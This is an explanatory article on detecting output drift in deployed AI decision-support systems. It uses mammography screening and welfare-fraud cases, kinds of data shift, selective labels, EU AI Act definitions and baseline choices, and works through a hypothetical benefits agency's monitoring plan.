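# Detecting output drift in deployed AI decision-support systems

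## What output drift is and why outputs are monitored

An AI decision-support system gives a recommendation, score or label for a case, and a person then decides what to do. Hospitals use such systems to help read scans, and public bodies use them to pick out applications for staff to check more closely. Before release, the developer tests the system and documents how it behaved. Conditions then change, and sometimes the software does too, so after a year or two the outputs may no longer match the documentation. Output drift is a lasting change in a deployed system's outputs, measured against a stated baseline. The baseline is the rate, or the level of agreement with human judgement, expected if the system works as documented.

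UK breast screening services normally have two specialists read each mammogram, and they recall a woman for further tests if the images look suspicious. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined whether a Google system could replace one of the readers. On past mammograms from 115,973 women, the system recommended recall in 6.5% of cases. The researchers then connected it to live screening at 12 sites in London, where they recorded its outputs but nobody acted on them. After about two weeks, the system was recommending recall for 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The system could still tell cancer from healthy tissue as well as before. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen breast with cancer above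 one without, was 0.98 in both phases. The recall rate rose because the researchers had set the cut-off score for recall on images from about 2016, and it no longer suited the women screened and the machines used in 2023.

In the UK, people who claim Universal Credit, a state benefit, can ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for an advance before their first payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (December 2025) describes a machine-learning model that scores these requests for fraud risk and refers the high-risk ones to an employee, who approves or declines them. The employee receives no risk rating and does not know that the model made the referral. In October 2026, DWP stated in an answer published as UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. A month later, it was testing a model that selects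 Universal Credit claims for review, again with staff making all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

A hypothetical benefits agency receives 2,000 applications a month. Its system recommends some of them for further checks, and a caseworker decides what happens next. When the provider (the company that developed the system) validated it, the system recommended checks for 12% of applications. The agency, as deployer, should therefore expect about 240 recommendations for checks a month.

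### Three signals

The simplest measure for the agency to monitor is the recommendation rate, the share of cases in a period that receive a given output. If referrals rise from 240 to 320 a month out of 2,000 cases and stay there, the rate has risen from 12% to 16%, and the agency should find out why.

A second signal is output that disadvantages a group, which can happen even when the overall referral rate holds steady, because referrals can move from one group of applicants to another. A higher rate for one group does not by itself show that the model disadvantages it, since its applications may contain more errors. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the year to March 2025, therefore compared how often the model referred each group with how often those referrals proved correct. For some age groups the model made more referrals and a smaller share of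 them were correct, and the department decided to retrain it.

The remaining signal is lasting disagreement with assessors, the professionals who judge the same cases as the system (in the agency, the caseworkers). If caseworkers used to override one referral in five and now override half, either the system or the caseworkers have changed. Agreement is harder to interpret because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a system's output even when they should reject it.

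Amsterdam saw two of these signals together in Smart Check, a system that labelled welfare applications as worth investigating or not. According to the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch algorithm register, staff checked each label before anyone investigated, and a different employee made the final decision. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a higher share ending in rejection. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that the 2023 pilot mostly led to more investigations and was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved one. The city had also reweighted its training data to remove a bias against applicants without Dutch nationality, but in the pilot the system was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants. The city shelved the system that November.

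### Why outputs drift

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts changes in the data into three types by which part of the relation between X and Y has changed, where X is the information the system has about a case and Y is the correct answer.

In covariate shift, the mix of cases changes, so P(X) changes, but the correct answer for any given case stays the same. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, give the example of a model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones. In the benefits agency, suppose that 10% of applicants are self-employed, and that the system refers 30% of them, because their incomes are irregular, and 10% of everyone else. The overall referral rate is then the documented 12%. If a local factory closes and the self-employed share rises to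 25%, the referral rate rises to 15%, or 300 referrals a month, although the system treats each application exactly as before.

Label shift is a change in how common the true condition is, P(Y), while cases with the condition look the same as before. A disease outbreak, for example, causes label shift for a diagnostic model. Suppose that 10% of the agency's applications contain a serious error, and that the system refers 75% of those and 5% of the sound ones. Out of 2,000 applications, it refers 150 with an error and 90 without, for a referral rate of 12%. Then a confusing new form raises the share with an error to 15%. The system now refers 225 applications with an error and 85 without, and the referral rate rises to 15.5%. An alarm on the referral rate would go off, even though the share of referrals that are correct has risen from 62.5% to 73%.

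Amsterdam's system had a gap of this sort from the first day. More than half of the cases in its training data were labelled "investigation worthy", while staff working without the system had flagged about 7% of the people they dealt with. Lighthouse Reports suspects that this left the cut-off too low for real applications.

In concept drift, the relationship between a case and its correct answer, P(Y|X), changes while the cases stay the same. Guan and colleagues mention new clinical guidelines, under which the same patient gets a different diagnosis. For the agency, it might be a new law that lets applicants hold more savings. Many of the same applicants would no longer need checking, but the system would keep referring them. Monitoring the recommendation rate would not reveal this, because the outputs depend only on the inputs and the software. If neither changes, the rate stays the same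 apart from chance, however wrong the recommendations have become. Caseworkers who know the new law may start to override them, which would show up as disagreement between caseworkers and the system.

Terms vary between papers. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, uses "label drift" for a shift in the model's own predictions, which is closer to output drift than to label shift as defined here. Real episodes also tend to involve more than one kind of shift. Kelly and colleagues attribute their jump in recalls to newer mammography machines combined with a different mix of cases, and note that the human readers had also changed their habits.

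The fourth cause is a change in the system itself. Someone may change the cut-off. Kelly and colleagues did this deliberately after their first two weeks, and the recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The provider may also release a new version. Guan and colleagues describe a study that gave GPT-4, a language model, the same radiology exam questions several months apart. The model chose a different answer 25.5% of the time, though some of that may be the ordinary randomness of language models.

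The data feed can also break. If the income field starts to arrive empty and the agency's software reads an empty field as zero, referrals can jump overnight. Other upstream changes are harder to notice. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 machines in the UK and found a range of image-processing versions, settings and dose levels. The audit did not measure how these differences affect AI software. But in Kelly and colleagues' archive, the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model of machine and 6.3% of those imaged on an older model from the same manufacturer.

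### Why not simply track accuracy?

An operator who had the correct answers would have little need to monitor the recommendation rate. Guan and colleagues formally describe monitoring with and without correct answers. With them, the operator computes a measure of performance m, such as accuracy, and raises an alarm when m(now) < m(validation) − δ, where δ is the drop the operator will tolerate. Without them, the operator compares the current distribution of outputs with that of an earlier period and raises an alarm when the distance between the two exceeds a threshold. If the system's only outputs are "refer" and "do not refer", this means comparing two recommendation rates.

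The correct answers needed to check a model's outputs often arrive late. Kelly and colleagues followed the women in their archive for 39 months to establish which of them had cancer, including tumours found between screenings or at the next one. Two weeks into the live run, they had no comparable follow-up and used the recall rate as a proxy. Dolin and colleagues add that correct answers can be expensive to obtain or may never arrive. According to Naveed and colleagues, this is why operators use drift in inputs and outputs to estimate how well a model is performing.

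A worse problem for many systems is that the decision itself determines whether anyone ever learns the answer. This is usually called selective labels, a term that *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) traces to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. D'Amour encountered the problem while advising a microlending company that had repayment records only for loans its officers had approved. He could look up what happened when the officers had approved a loan that the AI system predicted would default, but not when they had refused one that the system would have approved, because that loan was never made.

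The same gap appears in other fields. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a defendant held in jail before trial has no chance to miss a court date, so nobody can tell whether the prediction for that person was right. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that in child welfare, some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, are observed only for the cases that staff screen in for investigation. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes the resulting problem in terms of two probabilities. The operator wants P(Y=1|X), the chance that a case with features X has the condition. The records give P(Y=1|X, D=1), the same chance among cases where a human decided to act, and the two can differ greatly.

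The benefits agency is in the same position as the agency in the child-welfare case. It checks up to 240 applications a month and learns how many of those contained an error. The other 1,760 mostly go through to payment. The agency can work out how often a referral is right, but it cannot tell from its records how many errors the system misses.

One way around this is to check some cases at random. DWP does this with its advances model. Employees receive a mix of high-risk requests and a randomly chosen control group, and don't know which is which. From that comparison, the department estimates that the model is around three times as effective as random selection at finding risky requests. The drawback is that some people go through a check even though nothing in their request is suspicious. The "correct answer" is also still a human decision, since the department counts a referral as correct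 when an employee refuses payment. The total amount of fraud remains uncertain. DWP told MPs in a letter that it infers the figure from its wider fraud statistics, and its estimate for 2024/25 ranged from £0m to £60m.

### What a change in outputs can and cannot show

An output signal is evidence that something changed, but not that the system is wrong. The closed factory and the confusing form each moved the agency's rate by at least three points, though the system had not become worse at its job in either case.

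The system can also become less accurate while the number of referrals stays the same, which is more dangerous because no alarm goes off. In an ordinary month, the agency has 150 correct referrals and 90 wrong ones. If a fault in the data feed hid one kind of error and made some sound applications look suspicious, the agency might lose 100 correct referrals and gain 100 wrong ones. The total would still be 240, but only 50 would be correct.

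| In one month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Referred, contains an error | 150 | 50 |
| Referred, sound | 90 | 190 |
| Not referred, contains an error | 50 | 150 |
| Not referred, sound | 1,710 | 1,610 |
| Recommendation rate | 12% | 12% |
| Share of referrals that are right | 62.5% | 20.8% |
| Share of applications with an error that the system refers | 75% | 25% |

The agency would find out about part of this. As caseworkers finished their checks, they would find far fewer errors than before, provided that they judged the evidence for themselves and did not rely on the referral. The extra 100 errors among the applications that were not referred would not appear in the records.

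A Norwegian comparison shows that a model's outputs can change substantially while the rate of high scores stays nearly the same, though in this case the change was mostly for the better. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of a commercial mammography system, Transpara, on the same 117,709 screening examinations. The old version gave its highest risk score to 10.1% of the examinations and the new one to 10.7%. Among the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the share with the highest score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. Of these cancers, 58 moved up to the highest score and 11 dropped out of it, a net gain of 47. The new version also gave the highest score to more of the women whom radiologists had recalled and found to be healthy, 31.4% compared with 25.2%.

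## Turning the documented purpose into expectations that can be checked

Before claiming that a system no longer behaves as documented, an operator has to know which documents count. Article 3(12) of the EU's 2024 AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use that the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation all count as evidence of that use.

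The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add that providers should describe the system's functions without leaving its scope ambiguous. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not exclude a use that the provider's marketing promotes. The guidelines are not binding and are still a draft. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

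The benefits agency's first job is to collect these documents and look for contradictions. In its brochure, the provider says the system "supports caseworkers by flagging incomplete applications". If the provider also promises in its sales slides that the system will catch fraud, the system has two purposes that can require different outputs. An application without a payslip, for example, is incomplete but not necessarily fraudulent. The agency would have to ask the provider which purpose it had tested the system for.

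Another Commission draft, *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, covers the reporting of serious incidents. It explains that a system malfunctions when one of its functions does not perform as intended, or when the system falls short of the performance stated in its technical documentation. An operator can check the second condition only if the documentation contains a performance figure. In the agency's case, the data-feed fault that cut the share of correct referrals to 20.8% would clearly count as a malfunction, but the extra referrals after the confusing new form might not.

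The draft lists "misclassifications", without qualification, among its examples of incidents and malfunctions. Read literally, this includes the agency's system referring 90 sound applications in an ordinary month, even though its validation predicted these errors. It makes more sense to compare the number of errors with the documented number. The reporting duty applies only when an incident or malfunction leads to one of the serious harms listed in the Act.

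### From a sentence to numbers

In "flagging incomplete applications", "incomplete" could mean that a document is missing or that the figures do not add up. The difference matters for the self-employed applicants, whose income can be irregular even when no document is missing. Suppose the provider defines an application as incomplete if a caseworker could not work out the right payment from it because something is missing or two entries conflict. This is what "serious error" meant in the earlier figures. With this definition, a caseworker can judge from an application whether the system should have flagged it.

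The agency should next list the outputs it expects from the system. "Flagging" implies only two, "refer for checks" and "do not refer". The system should not reject applications, move them down the queue or label anyone a suspected fraudster. The agency can check this by listing every distinct output caseworkers received in a month. It should also check which cases the system ran on. If the provider tested the system only on new claims, a referral on a renewal falls outside the documented conditions, even if the referral is correct. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* also lists off-label use and adherence to the instructions among the things to monitor.

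The expected frequency of 240 referrals a month comes from the validation and holds only for its mix of applicants. The agency should therefore record that mix, along with the separate referral rates for self-employed applicants and everyone else, so that it can calculate a new expected rate if the self-employed share changes.

The agency also needs to know how accurate the system should be for each group of applicants. If the provider measured accuracy only for applicants as a whole, the agency should record that gap and ask for each group's figures rather than assume that the system works equally well for everyone.

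The validation also gives a rough estimate of how often caseworkers should disagree with the system. In an ordinary month, the system refers 90 sound applications and misses 50 that contain an error. A caseworker who was always right would therefore disagree with it on 140 of 2,000 applications, or 7%. Caseworkers make mistakes and differ in their judgments, so the agency has to measure the actual rate of disagreement.

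The override rate can differ from the share of referrals that were wrong, because an override is a final decision that departs from the recommendation. Suppose caseworkers see at a glance that 48 of the 240 referrals need no checks, and override them. They check the other 192 as recommended, and find errors in 150 and none in 42. The override rate is 20% (48 of 240), but 37.5% of the referrals (90 of 240) were wrong.

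How often reviewers should disagree with a system depends on what the system is for. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes several tools at Stanford Medicine that use language models to search patient records. One looks for infections after surgery. It is meant to miss very few, even if that means many false alarms, so the hospital expects trained reviewers to confirm only 10% of the patients it flags. Another suggests patients who may be suitable for hospice care, and clinicians gave it positive feedback 81% of the time. If reviewers began to confirm 81% of the infection tool's flags, the hospital would have reason to worry, because the tool might be flagging only the obvious cases.

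Finally, before looking at the data, the agency has to write down what would count as a departure. Otherwise it is easy to explain away whatever turns up. The rule should cover falls as well as rises, because a drop in overrides from 20% to 1% could mean that the system has improved or that caseworkers have stopped checking its output. The size of change that triggers action depends on how much the figures vary by chance and how many alarms the staff can investigate.

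### Advice that people always follow

Many providers describe their systems as advisory in the documentation. The agency's provider might do this, for example, while six months of records show that caseworkers followed 1,438 of 1,440 referrals.

In the EU, a system's role in decisions can affect which rules apply to it. Annex III of the AI Act lists sensitive uses, and systems intended for them normally count as high-risk, which brings extra duties from December 2027. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's examples cover AI that materially influences decisions about people, such as their access to jobs, credit or benefits. Article 6(3) exempts systems that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making" (quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system*, 2026).

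An exempt system must also meet one of four conditions, which ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines* lists:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns or deviations in decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

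The Commission gives sorting documents as an example of an exempt task, according to ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. But an Annex III system never qualifies for the exemption if it profiles people, which roughly means using their personal data to evaluate or predict something about them. Software that only looks for blank fields might qualify, but the agency's system probably would not, because it scores applicants partly on how they earn their living.

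Calling the system advisory is not enough to exempt it either. Under the draft quoted by Data Protection Report, a provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". However, the kind of human involvement can help show that the system's task is narrow or preparatory.

A follow rate of nearly 100% does not prove that the system influences decisions, since the caseworkers may agree with it. Blind assessment, in which an assessor records a judgement before seeing the output, can separate the two explanations. Suppose caseworkers judging a sample of referred applications blind would send only 80% of them for checks, but send nearly all of them when they can see the referral. The output is then changing about 48 decisions a month, and "advisory" is no longer a good description. If they would also send nearly all of them when judging blind, the high follow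 rate reflects agreement. DWP's advances model comes close to blind assessment by design, because its referrals are unlabelled.

This is a practical test, and a court could use a different one. The provider is responsible for the classification, which depends on the system's intended purpose, not on how one agency uses it. But under Article 25, a deployer can take on the provider's duties if it changes the system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. An agency that began stopping payments automatically after every referral would run that risk.

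### What to record for each case

All of these comparisons require records of individual cases. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) recommends recording a system's inputs, outputs, states and errors in a searchable form with synchronised timestamps, so that researchers can later reconstruct what the system did. Decision support also needs a record of what its users did. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a platform for running AI on hospital images that prompts clinicians to record whether they agree with the output, what the correct label is, why they are uncertain and what happened next.

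For one application at the benefits agency, the record might look like this:

| Item | Example | What the agency cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Output and score | Refer, 74 out of 100 | Calculate the referral rate, or notice scores moving towards the cut-off |
| System version | 3.2 | Separate the effect of an update from a change in the applicants |
| Cut-off | 70 | Tell whether a rise in referrals comes from higher scores or a lower cut-off |
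| Input summary | New claim, self-employed, income field filled | Compare groups, compare the case mix with the validation, or spot a broken data feed |
| Time of each step | Output at 09:14, decision at 11:40 | Match a change in outputs to an update, or confirm that a blind judgement came first |
| Blind or later human judgement | Blind: needs checks | Measure disagreement without automation bias, or estimate how many errors the system misses |
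| Final decision and result | Checked, payslip missing | Calculate the override rate and the share of referrals that were correct |
| Reason for override | None | Distinguish a fault in the system from a new law or a new habit among caseworkers |

The score and the cut-off are easy to leave out, because caseworkers see only the referral. If a month produces 320 referrals instead of 240, an agency that has stored the scores can apply the documented cut-off of 70 to them. If 240 applications score 70 or more and another 80 score between 65 and 69, someone has lowered the cut-off. If all 320 score 70 or more, the scores have risen, and the cause may lie in the applicants, the data feed or a new version. If the agency had recorded only the referrals, it could not tell these cases apart.

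A gap in the records is hard to fill later. Shah and colleagues report no performance figure for a Stanford tool that identifies patients who could move to a less intensive care site, because the hospital introduced the tool before consistently collecting clinicians' feedback.

Storing every input in full would let the agency rerun any past case, but would also create a large store of sensitive data. One compromise is to keep a short summary of most cases and full inputs for a reference set, a fixed collection of past cases that the agency reruns to check for changed outputs. The PACS-AI team carried out a privacy assessment under Québec law and found no structural barrier to its own monitoring. The data stay inside the hospital, and each site can set its own rules on access and retention.

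The agency should also protect its logs from later changes. According to *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, after a serious incident a provider must inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect the investigation, and modifying log files can count as such an alteration.

Even complete logs may not show how well a system works. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) examines when data from everyday operation can support claims about performance. For instance, a log might prove that a caseworker opened and closed all 240 referrals but contain no evidence that the referrals were right.

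### Measures, owners and actions at Stanford

Someone also has to look at the records. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, an interview study, found that most institutions monitored their AI models ad hoc. One chief medical informatics officer recalled that the hospital had monitored nothing about five years earlier, and then decided to start with yearly checks.

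*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) divides Stanford Health Care's more systematic approach into three parts. System integrity covers whether the software runs without errors and whether changes to the surrounding IT have affected it. Performance covers whether its outputs stay accurate as medical practice and the input data change. Impact covers whether clinicians and patients still benefit. Each system's monitoring plan states what to measure, when to review the measures, who must act if one changes, and what they should do.

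Shah and colleagues applied this scheme to seven tools. To check integrity, the hospital logs errors and response times. It also periodically retrieves fresh copies of some patient records in its reference set and compares them with the originals, which can reveal a broken data feed or a change in how staff write their notes. To check performance, it reruns the reference set whenever the underlying language model changes, and it asks clinicians whether they agree with the outputs.

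Keyes (2025) explained in the talk *Trust but verify* that a rise in disagreement prompts the data science team to find and fix the cause. To check impact, the hospital looks at what happens after a clinician agrees. For the hospice tool, 20% of the patients whom clinicians confirmed were then referred for inpatient hospice care.

*Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier Stanford paper, includes a completed monitoring plan for a model that predicts peripheral arterial disease, a narrowing of the arteries that often affects the legs. It can take a year to learn whether a prediction was right, so the plan relies largely on faster signals. The machine-learning operations team tracks the model's inputs and outputs each month. Data scientists and a lead doctor track how many of the patients selected for outreach are contacted and tested. Every quarter in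 the first year, the data scientists decide whether to leave the model alone, update it or recommend retiring it. If the patients have become sicker but the model still works properly, they plan to leave it alone.

The plan's alert rules would need more detail before another organisation could copy them. One calls for an alert when the mean of the model's yes-or-no outputs changes by more than one standard deviation, which could mean the standard deviation of individual outputs or of the monthly rate. For the benefits agency, the standard deviation of individual outputs is about 32 percentage points, so the alert would not trigger until the referral rate reached 44%. The standard deviation of the monthly rate is only 0.7 points, so an alert based on it would trigger by chance in about one month out of three.

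### A specification for the benefits agency

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) describes organisations that give each model three owners: a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. The benefits agency can do the same with a senior caseworker, a data analyst and an IT lead. The agency's specification covers version 3.2 of the system, with a cut-off of 70, and applies only to new applications. The system's documented purpose is to help caseworkers by flagging applications from which they could not work out the right payment.

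| Measure | Expected | Departure | Review and owner | First action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types of output and case | "Refer" or "do not refer", on new applications | Any other output or type of case | Weekly, IT lead | Trace the cases and contact the provider |
| Version, cut-off and data feed | 3.2, 70, required fields filled | Any unplanned change, or a field that suddenly arrives empty | Daily, IT lead | Correct the fault and rerun the affected cases |
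| Outputs on the reference set | Same as at launch | Any changed output | Monthly and after each update, data analyst | Ask the provider what changed |
| Recommendation rate | 12% overall, 30% for self-employed applicants, 10% for others | A lasting rise or fall beyond chance, overall or in either group | Monthly, data analyst | Compare the case mix with the validation |
| Share of referrals that are correct | 62.5% overall; group figures requested from the provider | A lasting fall, overall or in one group | Monthly, once checks are complete, data analyst | Review a sample of wrong referrals |
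| Overrides | 20% of referrals | A lasting change in either direction | Monthly, senior caseworker | Read the recorded reasons and talk to caseworkers |
| Disagreement in blind assessments | To be measured before launch; 7% if caseworkers were always right | A lasting change from the measured level | Quarterly sample, senior caseworker | Have a second caseworker judge the disputed cases |
| Errors among applications not referred | 2.8%, or 50 out of 1,760 | A higher share in a random sample, beyond chance | Quarterly, data analyst | Look for a type of error that the system misses |
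| Errors corrected before payment | About 150 a month | A lasting fall | Quarterly, senior caseworker | Find out whether the system still helps caseworkers |

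## Choosing a baseline

The agency's specification compares most of its monthly figures with the provider's validation, but it could use other baselines. A badly chosen baseline can cause false alarms or hide a fault, and operators often have to make the choice themselves. Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release.

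| Baseline | What it can detect | What it misses | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's validation figures | Outputs that differ from the documentation, from the first day | Anything the provider did not measure | The test cases were old or had an unusual mix |
| Silent run at the agency | Later changes from how the system first behaved on local cases | Reactions of staff, and seasons outside the run | Someone changes the system after launch |
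| First months of live use | Later changes in outputs and overrides | Faults present since launch | Staff or settings have not yet settled |
| Same season last year | Changes that the season does not explain | Drift that had already happened by then | Last year's month was unusual |
| Other sites | Faults at one site | Faults at every site | Sites differ in their cases or equipment |
| Reference set | Changes in the software | Changes in the applicants, the law or the live data | The stored cases no longer resemble current ones |

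### Before launch

The provider's figures are the only baseline that can directly show whether the system behaves as documented, but they apply only to the provider's mix of cases. The agency's system refers 75% of applications with a serious error and 5% of sound ones. If half the applications in the provider's test sample had contained a serious error, the documented referral rate would have been 40%, and the agency's rate of 12% would look like a malfunction.

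Validation can also miss problems with local data. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model developed in Toronto to predict from ultrasound images whether an infant's swollen kidney would need surgery. On images held back from the original collection, its AUC was 0.90, and it correctly cleared 69% of the kidneys that did not need surgery. The team then ran it on new patients for five months without showing clinicians the results. The AUC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, and the model flagged all 523 kidneys, of which only 136 needed surgery.

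The new patients were younger, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, but giving the model the patient's age and the kidney's side barely helped. The main cause was that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs before feeding them to the model raised the AUC to about 0.85. The held-back images could not have revealed this, because they came from the same collection as the training images.

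In a silent run like this one, the system processes real cases at the site where people will use it, but staff do not see its outputs. The agency would learn how often the system refers the agency's own applicants. It would also get a blind assessment of every application, since caseworkers would decide without the system's advice.

*Design and implementation of a clinical decision support tool* (Tan, Durbin and colleagues, 2020) describes a silent run at NYU Langone Health in New York. The tool, part of a trial called PRIM-ER, alerts emergency department staff to patients who might benefit from palliative care. It applies fixed rules to health records instead of using machine learning, but it needs a baseline just as much. For four weeks in September 2018, it ran in the background without showing its alerts to staff. The alerts fired 844 times in about 9,000 patient visits at three sites,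 or roughly nine times per 100 visits. Since one visit could set off more than one alert, the share of patients flagged may have been lower.

This baseline went out of date soon after launch. One doctor responded to an alert with "please stop alerting me I just got here", a reaction that a silent run could not have revealed. The team restricted the most frequent alert to more urgent patients, removed the two criteria that triggered it most often and eventually suspended it. Other changes, such as alerting everyone on the care team, could have raised the count. After these changes, comparing the count with the September figure would have shown little about whether the tool was working properly. The team could have obtained a new baseline by applying the revised rules to the September records.

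A live system can also change its own future inputs. The PRIM-ER alert recommended palliative care consultations, and a previous consultation was one of its triggers. The tool could therefore have raised its own alert rate over time.

Silent runs have no agreed length. Kelly and colleagues wished theirs had lasted longer than eight weeks. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month run covering 1,052 admissions at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a worldwide review found hospitals conducting silent trials in very different ways, with no clear guidelines.

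The agency could make the baseline period long enough to measure the referral rate reliably in its smallest important group. One month would give it 2,000 applications, enough to estimate the overall referral rate to within about 1.5 percentage points. But only about 200 of these would come from self-employed people. If their true referral rate were 30%, the measured rate could easily fall between 24% and 36%.

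### After launch

An agency that skipped the silent run could use its first months of live operation as the baseline. For overrides it has little choice, because caseworkers cannot override a recommendation they have not seen. However, any fault present at launch becomes part of the baseline. Suppose the income field arrives empty from the first day, so the system refers 16% of applications, and the agency adopts 16% as its baseline. The fault triggers no alarm, but one goes off a year later when an engineer repairs the data feed and the rate drops to 12%.

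NHS Education for Scotland's *SPC charts*, a guide to control charts (graphs that help separate real changes from chance), advises fixing a baseline only if the baseline period shows no unusual variation. It recommends at least 20 data points for its standard chart. This advice is sensible but would not catch the empty income field, because a rate that is wrong every week can still be steady. Before adopting a live baseline, the agency should compare it with the provider's figures and have caseworkers judge a sample of applications blind.

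If applications from seasonal workers raise the referral rate to 15% every January, a comparison with December will produce a false alarm each time. A comparison with the previous January avoids this, but relies on a single month that may have been unusual. Even if nothing has changed, the difference between two ordinary months has a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, compared with 0.7 for the difference between one month and a fixed rate.

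Comparing a month with the same month a year earlier also ignores the 11 months in between. NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Making data count* (2019) gives an example in which the average hospital stay in December was about the same as a year earlier, so the commentary concluded that performance had not changed. A chart of consecutive months showed that this December was the seventh month in a run of improvement. The guide also notes that Easter and Ramadan move from year to year and that flu is unpredictable. It recommends tracking whatever causes the seasonal effect instead of relying on the calendar month. The agency could do this by calculating a separate rate for seasonal workers.

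Another way to smooth out the seasons is to compare each month with the average of the previous 12, but this baseline moves with the outputs. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), which tests drift detection on e-commerce data, distinguishes a moving reference of this kind from a fixed one collected before any drift. A moving reference can help date a sudden jump, but it absorbs slow drift.

Suppose the agency's referral rate starts at 12% and rises by 0.2 percentage points a month. The gap between the current rate and the average of the previous 12 months settles at 1.3 points, so an alarm set at 2 points never goes off. After two years, the system refers 16.8% of applications. With a fixed baseline of 12%, the same alarm would have gone off within the first year.

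### Comparing sites

Other sites that use the same system can serve as a baseline, because they experience many of the same seasons and national events. *Detecting change in comparison to peers in NHS prescribing data* (Walker, Bacon and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for comparing general practices in England with each other, and for doing the same with the 209 local bodies that planned health services. The method monitors doctors' prescribing, but could equally monitor a system's recommendations.

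Each month, the website OpenPrescribing ranks every practice by percentile on measures such as the share of its prescriptions for desogestrel, a contraceptive, that are for an expensive brand. For most measures, a higher percentile is worse. The software averages the practice's percentile over 12 months. It then keeps a running total of later departures from this average, ignoring small ones, and sends an alert when the total becomes large enough. If prescriptions of a drug rise everywhere each winter, the percentiles should stay roughly the same and nobody should get an alert.

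However, a site's percentile can change because of what other sites do. One local body began at about the 9th percentile for branded desogestrel and had reached the 27th by August 2013, at first largely because others were switching to the cheap generic version. This alert is useful for prescribing, because the body had fallen behind, but a similar alert at the benefits agency could start a search for a fault that does not exist.

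Percentiles can also hide the size of a change. In another case that Walker and colleagues report, a move from the 100th percentile to the 99th corresponded to a fall in branded prescribing from 62.2% to 34.8%. The agency should therefore look at referral rates as well as the ranking. Rates are also the only way to notice a fault that all sites share, because the ranking would not change if version 3.3 raised every agency's referral rate by four points.

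Radiology departments in the US can already make such comparisons through *Assess-AI*, an American College of Radiology registry that compares a site's results with national benchmarks and with facilities of a similar type and region. It also records the imaging equipment, protocols and software version, which matter because the same software can behave differently on different machines. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) tested one commercial product on 22,673 examinations from three devices at six Swiss screening sites, and calculated the best cut-off for each device as well as a general one. Software at a site with an uncommon machine might look faulty next to its peers when the only problem is a cut-off that doesn't suit the machine.

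### Rerunning the same cases

With a reference set, changes in the applicants don't affect the comparison. If the agency reruns the same 500 past applications each time, any changed output must come from the software, its settings or randomness in the system. Running the set twice on the same version shows how much randomness to expect.

If an update changes the output for 1% of applications, a random set of 500 has a 99% chance of containing at least one of them, while a set of 100 has only a 63% chance. But if the update affects one application in 1,000, even the set of 500 has about a 60% chance of containing none. The agency should therefore deliberately add rare types of application, along with some that score close to the cut-off.

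Drift checks should also compare outputs case by case, because opposite changes can cancel out in the totals. Larsen and colleagues looked at 200 cancers diagnosed between screenings. The old version of the mammography system gave 90 of them its highest risk score and the new version gave it to 89, although 23 cancers had moved up to that score and 24 had dropped below it.

A stored set cannot show that the applicants or the law have changed. It also bypasses the live data feed, unless the agency periodically retrieves fresh copies of the records, as Stanford does. The set also becomes outdated; if the agency chose its cases before the confusing new form arrived, they would not test how an update handles that form. The agency can add recent cases each year while continuing to run the old ones. It should not give the cases to the provider, who might tune the system to them.

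### Adjusting for case mix

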